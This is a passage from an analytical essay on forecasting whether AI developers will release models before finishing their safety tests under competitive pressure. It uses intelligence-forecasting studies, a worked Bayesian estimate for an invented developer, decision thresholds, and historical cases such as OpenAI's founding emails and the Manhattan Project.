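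Yarhi-Milo did not test whose judgments of intentions were right, which would have required establishing what German and Soviet leaders believed they intended at the time. Her study therefore can't show whether personal impressions are better or worse evidence than weapons counts. Relying on impressions turned out very badly for Chamberlain and rather well for Reagan, but two famous examples aren't enough to establish a success rate.

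Both habits have equivalents in AI. Dario Amodei used to work at OpenAI, and Elon Musk co-founded it with Sam Altman and others, so these rivals have strong personal impressions of one another, some formed many years ago. Analysts who have never met them may instead count chips and data centres.

### How often the forecasts are right

Intelligence services rarely measure the accuracy of their forecasts, but one Canadian unit made it possible to measure its own. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts then determined what had happened.

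In 94% of cases, the analysts had been on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which takes account of confidence:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts scored 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

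Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's well-known study of political experts. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the Canadian analysts were underconfident, particularly on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of this by making the probabilities more extreme:

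$$t = \frac{f^{2.2}}{f^{2.2} + (1-f)^{2.2}}$$

The adjustment turns a 75% forecast into one of about 92%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. But the value 2.2 was chosen to fit these forecasts, and the paper warns other organisations not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own record.

The sample leaves out about 16% of the unconditional forecasts, which had no number because the analysts had used vague words such as "might", and about 20% of the rest, which had ambiguous outcomes. The score worsened but was still good when Mandel and Barnes assigned middling values to the ambiguous outcomes (0.090) and when they treated the vague forecasts as 50% (0.097).

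The study excluded conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, Y is likely", which made up 15% of all the judgments in the reports. This is a more serious limitation for judging AI developers, because a forecast of what a developer would do if a rival pulled ahead is conditional. The Canadian scores therefore provide little evidence of how accurate such a forecast would be.

Many of the questions may also have been easy. The forecasts included predictions that something would *not* happen, so an analyst could have done well by usually predicting no change. Still, the analysts did nearly as well on the questions that experts had labelled harder. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, found no evidence that easy topics explained most of the good results.

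### Why famous failures mislead

Governments hold inquiries after surprise attacks, but not after years in which their analysts correctly predicted peace. Kent claimed that his office's formal estimates had been right in hundreds of cases, few of which anyone remembers. He had an interest in saying so, but the Canadian figures make the claim plausible.

Studying only failed forecasts makes failure look more common than it is, and it can also lead historians to blame the wrong cause. Suppose an intelligence service predicts 1,000 times that a rival won't attack, and is right 990 times. Its analysts relied on the rival's past caution in all ten failures, but also in 950 of the correct predictions. Historians who study only the failures might blame that reliance, even though it misled the analysts in only 10 of 960 cases, or about 1%. If the analysts stopped relying on past caution, they would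 probably raise many more false alarms.

A successful warning can also look mistaken in the record if it leads a government to prepare and the rival then calls off its attack.

High average accuracy can be misleading when the important events are rare. If attacks follow 1% of forecasts, a forecaster who always gives a 0% chance of attack will be right 99% of the time and miss every attack. An observer of AI developers should therefore track both the overall accuracy of the forecasts and the share of serious safety lapses they predicted.

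### What carries over to AI developers

The Cuba and Ukraine cases both suggest that analysts should ask how large a risk the rival thinks it is taking. An analyst may reason that no company would release a model that had failed a biological weapons test, because a disaster would ruin it. That reasoning fails if the company's engineers think the test exaggerates the danger, or if its chief executive never saw the result.

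The Israeli "conception" of 1973 shows the risk of relying on one precondition. "They never launch without a safety report" may be a good rule for years, until the developer changes its plans. An analyst using such a rule should write down in advance what would count against it, such as a new policy or the departure of the person who enforced it.

As RYAN showed, an observer who tracks enough warning signs will always find something alarming, so the observer should find out how often each sign appears at developers that go on to finish their tests.

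The comparison with states is weaker in other ways. Russia had to move well over 100,000 troops to invade Ukraine, and satellites could photograph them. A developer can skip a safety test without moving anything, so outsiders should expect much less warning. Developers' plans also change faster, so a forecast about them can be out of date within weeks. Sadat kept to his decision for about a year, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days before its planned launch month.

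Observers of AI companies have sources that Kent lacked, including published research and models that anyone can test. Companies also hire from one another, so many people know from experience how a rival makes its launch decisions, although their knowledge goes out of date and they may be biased if they left on bad terms.

AI developers also release new models far more often than countries go to war. If forecasters had recorded, before every major launch since the start of 2025, the probability that the safety report would appear on time, they would already have dozens of results to score.

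## Turning the evidence into a probability and a decision

Anyone recording a forecast before a launch has to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a policy clause, a delayed model and an executive's speech. This section shows how to do that, using an invented developer called R as an example. All numbers about R and the organisations watching it are illustrative.

The observer is a government safety institute. If R releases a model without testing it properly, the institute wants to test the model itself within days, which it can do only if it has kept staff and computing power free. So it asks whether R, if a rival releases a clearly stronger model, will release a model within the next six months before finishing the tests R's own framework requires. The question refers to the framework as it stands when the institute asks.

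### The worked estimate

The institute starts with a probability of 40% and has four pieces of public evidence. R's framework has a competitor clause that lets R relax its safeguards. Last year R held back a finished model, saying the model needed more safety work. This spring R dismissed two members of its safety staff, and its chief executive has since called for the whole industry to slow down.

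The institute estimates how common each signal is among developers that would release early under pressure and among developers that would finish their tests. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio.

| Signal | Would release early | Would finish testing | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor clause | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 44% |
| Held back a finished model | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 29% |
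| Dismissed safety staff | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 38% |
| Leader urges slowing down | 63% | 70% | 0.9 | 35% |

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, and each ratio multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 1.2 \times 0.5 \times 1.5 \times 0.9 = 0.54$$

Converting back, 0.54 / 1.54 is about 35%. The order of the signals makes no difference.

The delay affects the answer most. Without it the probability would be 52%, so the institute should think hard about why R delayed. The rates of 10% and 20% assume that developers hold back finished models only for safety. Suppose another 30% of each group do so for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and call it caution. Then 40% of the early releasers and 50% of the others would have delayed a model. That weakens the ratio to 0.8 and raises the final probability to about 46%.

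### Choosing the starting figure

The 40% should come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to R's to show how often such things happen. The institute could count any of these:

| Reference class | Cases | Released before finishing tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launches by frontier developers since 2025 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Other developers' launches within six months of a rival's stronger model | 20 | 8 | 40% |
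| R's own launches under that kind of pressure | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The largest class consists mostly of launches without much pressure, so its rate doesn't measure how often developers release early under pressure. R's own record fits best but contains only two cases. The middle class is a reasonable compromise, and the institute can still give R's history some weight. If it treats the middle class as worth ten cases, four of them early releases, and adds R's two, one of them early, it gets 5 out of 12, or 42%.

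It is worth counting before judging, even if that feels crude, because experts who skip the counting have a poor record. Mellers and colleagues (2015) note in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* that political experts forecasting up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, and sometimes even chance.

Counts of safety lapses miss some cases because outsiders don't see every unfinished test. If they detect only two-thirds of early releases, the true figure in the middle reference class is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The same four signals lower a starting probability of 60% to 55%, and one of 20% to 17%. The choice of reference class therefore matters more than all four signals together and deserves more of the institute's time.

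The institute must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If it had calculated the 40% only from developers with competitor clauses, that figure would already reflect the clause, and the institute would have to drop the ratio of 1.2.

### Three reports of one delay

Suppose the institute's file on the delay contains R's blog post, along with a newspaper article and an analyst's newsletter that repeat it. Someone in a hurry enters 0.5 for each. The combined ratio for the delay becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the final probability falls from 35% to about 12%. R now looks quite safe, but only because the same blog post was counted three times.

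The remedy is to ask how much each new item adds to what the institute already knows. For a second report $E_2$ that arrives after a first report $E_1$, the right ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{ R would release early})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{ R would finish testing})}$$

A newspaper that only summarises company announcements would have printed this announcement whichever kind of developer R is, so the article has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the probability. If the reporter had instead found two engineers who said that the model was ready and that a bad test result had stopped the launch, their account might justify a further ratio of 0.7, because a developer with a commercial reason for the delay could not easily produce those engineers.

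Signals that look separate can also share a cause. R's communications team may have planned the chief executive's speech around the delay. If so, anyone who knew about the delay should have expected the speech, and the speech's ratio would move from 0.9 to 1, raising the final probability to just under 38%. The change is small here because the speech was weak evidence. With strong signals, accounting for the overlap can change the final probability more than any of the individual judgements does.

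A plausible result doesn't prove that the analyst combined the evidence correctly. An analyst who judged the delay to be partly commercial, and so used 0.8, but then counted the delay three times would get 36%, almost the same as the original answer.

### Tests of a structured method

Intelligence agencies usually try to prevent errors like these with structured techniques. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised to stop analysts from favouring the explanation they thought of first. The analyst lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

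In R's case, an analyst might score the delay −1 against "R will release early" and the dismissals −1 against "R will finish its tests", and call the other two signals neutral, which leaves the hypotheses tied. ACH doesn't use the 40% starting figure or produce a probability, and it reflects the judgement that the delay is stronger evidence than the dismissals only if the analyst happens to rate the delay more harshly.

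Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just trained in it. Each analyst read about a man from a fictional region with four tribes. They learned what share of the population belonged to each tribe and how common twelve characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language. They then estimated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. A standard calculation gave probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes.

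| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per probability, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation between ratings of a clue's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that ACH makes analysts worse. But it is evidence against the claim that ACH makes them more accurate. The last row favours ACH, since its users were much better at recognising which clues mattered. Among those users, though, this skill was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their probabilities.

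Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH with vaguer evidence, which addresses the possible objection that real evidence never arrives as exact percentages. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using phrases such as "highly likely" and tips from informants of varying reliability. ACH users were no more consistent than people with no method, and both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The task had no correct answers, so the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy, and the participants weren't analysts. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, tried ACH on 191 law students judging a criminal case. It made no difference to how likely they thought the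 suspect was to be guilty, though only about a third of those taught the method reported using its matrix.

Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse. This is the most worrying result for anyone judging AI developers. A table with one row per item seems to encourage this mistake, because the blog post, the article and the newsletter would each get a row.

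The matrix is still useful for laying out evidence because it makes the analyst consider each item under both hypotheses. The institute could keep the rows and columns, put all reports of one event in a single row, and replace the consistency ratings with the two percentages that make up a likelihood ratio.

### Adjusting and pooling forecasts

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than ACH did. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. Suppose an analyst at the institute gives 60% to safety, 40% to a software fault and 30% to a chip shortage as the main reason for R's delay. These total 130%, so the adjustment takes 10 points off each, leaving 50%, 30% and 20%. In the experiment, this adjustment cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 adjusted forecasts cut it to 9, and averaging only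 three gave most of that further improvement.

Part of that improvement arises because averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, which reduces large errors even if the individual forecasts are random. Someone who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25% would have been wrong by 13.5 points on average, and a typical analyst did no better even after the adjustment. The pooled forecast was clearly better. It also ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew, which wouldn't happen if the forecasts were random.

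Pooling estimates works when people make different mistakes. Suppose three analysts put R at 35%, 12% and 46%, and the 12% comes from counting the blog post three times. The average is 31%, so the error has a limited effect. If all three had made that mistake, the average would be 12%. Shared training can have a similar effect. Karvetski and Mandel report that in one experiment, pooled judgments were more accurate before the participants used ACH than after, and the gap widened in larger groups. The method had probably pushed many of them towards the same errors, which averaging can't remove. The institute should therefore collect its analysts' estimates before they discuss the case, and ask some of them to work from different sources.

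How much pooling improves real intelligence work is less certain. Mandel (2019), who had recommended pooling in earlier papers, urged some scepticism about a report that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community had outperformed traditional analysis. Training individual forecasters seems to help a little too. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in tournaments over four years. That would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19.

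### Writing the forecast down

A bare "35%" hides how easily the number could change. The institute can show this by varying the most doubtful inputs. With a start of 30% and a ratio of 0.5 for the delay, the result is 26%. With a start of 50% and a ratio of 0.8, it is 56%. An honest entry in the record might read:

> The estimate is 35%, with a plausible range of 26% to 56%. It depends mainly on the reference class and on why R delayed its last model. It would rise to 52% if the delay proved purely commercial.

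The range describes how firmly the institute holds its estimate. It isn't a second forecast, and nobody should pick whichever end suits them.

If no rival releases a stronger model, the institute cancels the forecast. Otherwise it calculates the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The 35% forecast would score 0.42 if R released early and 0.12 if R finished its tests. The mistaken 12% forecast would score 0.77 and 0.01 in those cases. If R finishes its tests, the analyst who triple-counted the blog post will therefore look like the better forecaster. That advantage disappears over many similar cases. If such developers release early 35% of the time, forecasts of 35% will average 0.23 and forecasts of 12% will average 0.28. Keeping the individual ratios on file also lets the institute check whether, say, dismissals of safety staff are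 more common at developers that go on to release early.

### When to act on the estimate

The institute now has to decide whether to keep its testing team free. If it does and R finishes its own tests, the team will have sat idle, a loss of 1. If it doesn't and R releases early, an untested model will stay in use for weeks longer than necessary, and the extra loss is 3.

| | R finishes its tests | R releases early |
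|---|---|---|
| Institute keeps a team ready | 1 | 0 |
| Institute does not | 0 | 3 |

These are losses compared with the best choice in each case. Let $p$ be the probability that R releases early, $C$ the cost of needless hedging and $L$ the extra loss from failing to hedge. Keeping the team ready has an expected loss of $(1-p)C$, and not doing so has an expected loss of $pL$. Hedging is better when $pL > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

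$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

With losses of 1 and 3, the threshold is 25%. The institute should keep the team at 35%, where its expected loss is 0.65 with the team and 1.05 without, and send the team elsewhere at 12%. Counting the blog post three times therefore reverses the decision.

The disagreement about R's motive also moves the estimate, from 35% to 46%, but both figures are above the 25% threshold, so the institute can leave that question open. Checking the reference class would be more useful, because a starting figure below about 29% would bring the final estimate under the threshold. Working out the threshold early saves effort because it shows which uncertainties could change the decision.

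The costs are estimates too. If the extra loss were 1.5 instead of 3, the threshold would be 40%, and the same 35% forecast would be too low to justify keeping the team. Rival companies are also tempted to count only their own costs. Suppose a company is considering shortening its own tests to hedge against R. If doing this needlessly would cost the company 1 and the public another 5, and the extra loss is again 3, the threshold is 67% counting everyone's costs but 25% counting only the company's.

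### Estimates that bring about what they fear

The rule above fails if the hedge changes the probability it was based on. A competitor that hedges by shortening its own tests gives R a reason to hurry, whereas a team of testers waiting at an institute does not.

Suppose a competitor would lose 10 if R released early while it stood still, 7 if R released early and it had hurried too, and 1 if it hurried but R did not release early. If the probability of an early release is 35%, the competitor's expected loss is 3.1 from hurrying and 3.5 from standing still, so it hurries. But if R notices and becomes 45% likely to release early, the expected loss from hurrying rises to 3.7, which is more than the 3.5 from standing still. Hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of an early release by less than about 7 percentage points.

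The competitor will have trouble learning from this mistake. If R does release early, the forecast will score well and the competitor will conclude that its suspicion was sound, even though its own haste may have caused R to hurry. A forecaster who can influence the outcome should therefore record both the forecast and what they did in response to it.

OpenAI's founding is close to a real example of this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' emails, which became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk and two OpenAI blog posts. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with safety as a central requirement.

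OpenAI was competing hard before its launch. On the day it was publicly announced, Altman told Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined OpenAI, and suggested raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

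That is good advice when hedging is cheap and doesn't provoke anyone. Here the hedge was a second well-funded laboratory. By September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They told Musk that the control he was demanding over OpenAI would let him become a dictator too. In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without dramatic action. Brockman replied with an email that laid out plans for custom hardware and a massive data centre and promised that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race.

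Musk left soon afterwards. According to OpenAI, he said Google needed a relevant competitor. He later founded xAI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. An attempt to stop one company from reaching powerful AI alone thus contributed to a race among at least four companies.

It is uncertain how far the founders' fear caused that race. Facebook was already offering researchers enormous salaries in 2016, so Google would have had competitors anyway, and a more safety-minded rival might in principle have improved everyone's habits. The emails are also a selection, because Musk and OpenAI each chose which ones to use in their bitter dispute. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that in 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Even so, the emails show intelligent people quickly turning a worry about a rival into a plan that gave the rival more reason to hurry.

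German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had a uranium programme by the following April. American scientists believed for most of the war that they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, according to the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. But the German effort began to falter in 1941, after a physicist wrongly ruled out graphite as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons to sustain a reactor's chain reaction. In June 1942, Hitler decided against an all-out effort because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022).

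The Allies knew almost nothing of this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later wrote that he had to assume Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him as saying that any other assumption "would have been unsound and dangerous".

The threshold rule partly supports him. If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been 99 times as bad as a needless American project, even a 1% chance of that monopoly justified starting. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also accepts that the scientists were right to press for the project in 1942, given what they knew. But the harm from a needless project went beyond wasted money. The project created a weapon that might otherwise have taken years longer to appear, and Soviet spies copied its secrets, which helped the Soviet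 Union test a bomb in 1949. If those effects had made a needless project 30 times as bad as first assumed, the threshold would have been 23%.

The project also continued after its original reason disappeared. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit of the Alsos mission, which searched Europe for traces of German atomic research, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls asking other scientists who had joined because of Germany why they did not leave too. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

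The American fear of a German bomb was not strictly self-fulfilling, because it didn't cause Germany to build one, but it helped to produce a different nuclear-armed rival. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people who work on AI risk, draws the lesson that they should first make sure their opponent is racing. It also cites the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers. The United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500, while the Soviet Union had only 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956. The essay also notes that governments have erred in the other direction, since American estimates gave the Soviet Union a decade to build its first atomic bomb. It is therefore sensible to set a date for checking the estimate again and to decide beforehand what evidence would end the hedge. When Groves launched the Alsos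 mission in 1943, nobody had agreed what should happen if it found nothing.

### Responses that still make sense if the estimate is wrong

An observer whose estimate could be 12%, 35% or 46%, depending on a few debatable choices, should look for actions that are reasonable at all three.

| Response | If R would have finished its tests | If R would have released early | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
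| Conditional promise | Both sides keep testing | R has a reason to reconsider, and the promise lapses if it doesn't | Someone must judge whether R broke the condition |
| Private contact | A false rumour dies early | R learns that others have noticed | R can lie, and the talks may break competition law |
| Outside audit | The auditor confirms it | The auditor can warn others before the launch | R must agree to it, or a law must require it |

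A competitor can make a *conditional promise*, which depends on what R does rather than on a guess about R's character. For example, it might announce that it will finish its own tests unless an independent evaluator confirms that R has released a model without finishing R's own tests. The competitor then doesn't need to know whether R is 12% or 46% likely to do so. If the evidence is unclear, the requirement stays in place, as under OpenAI's competitor clause.

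Someone outside the developer also needs to judge whether the condition has been met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the other project was safety-conscious and how close it was, so a developer that wanted to keep racing could always decide that the condition had not been met.

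Besides avoiding harm, promises of this kind may lead competitors to slow down, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues when one firm convincingly commits to slowing down. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* adds that a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private companies.

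*Private contact* takes very little effort and can correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. The institute could ask R why it dismissed its staff. A rival could tell R that it has heard R is dropping a test, and that it would prefer to keep its own. R may lie, but it may also give a detail the institute can check.

The OpenAI emails show both the value and the limits of private contact. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk, arguing that publishing AI research openly could increase the danger to the world, and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Within an hour Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now partly because it helped with recruitment. This candid account of OpenAI's intentions was much more useful than its public interviews,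 but Sutskever sent it only to Musk, Altman and Brockman. Asking privately helps only if the person asking has some way to get the candid answer, such as regular meetings at which each side expects to be asked again.

An *outside audit* would show the institute directly whether R had finished its tests. With perfect information, the institute would keep its team ready only when necessary and lose nothing. Without it, the better choice under the decision rule has an expected loss of 0.65 if the probability is 35%, 0.54 if it is 46% and 0.36 if it is 12%. An audit that costs less than 0.36 is therefore worth buying whichever of these estimates is right.

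Those figures assume a perfect audit, and real audits are worth less. An auditor who visits once a year can establish whether R finished last year's tests, which only gives the institute a better reference class. An auditor who works inside the company and sees the test schedule could warn the institute in the week before a launch, when it still has time to assemble a team. R's answer to a request for that access is also evidence, and the institute can give it a likelihood ratio.
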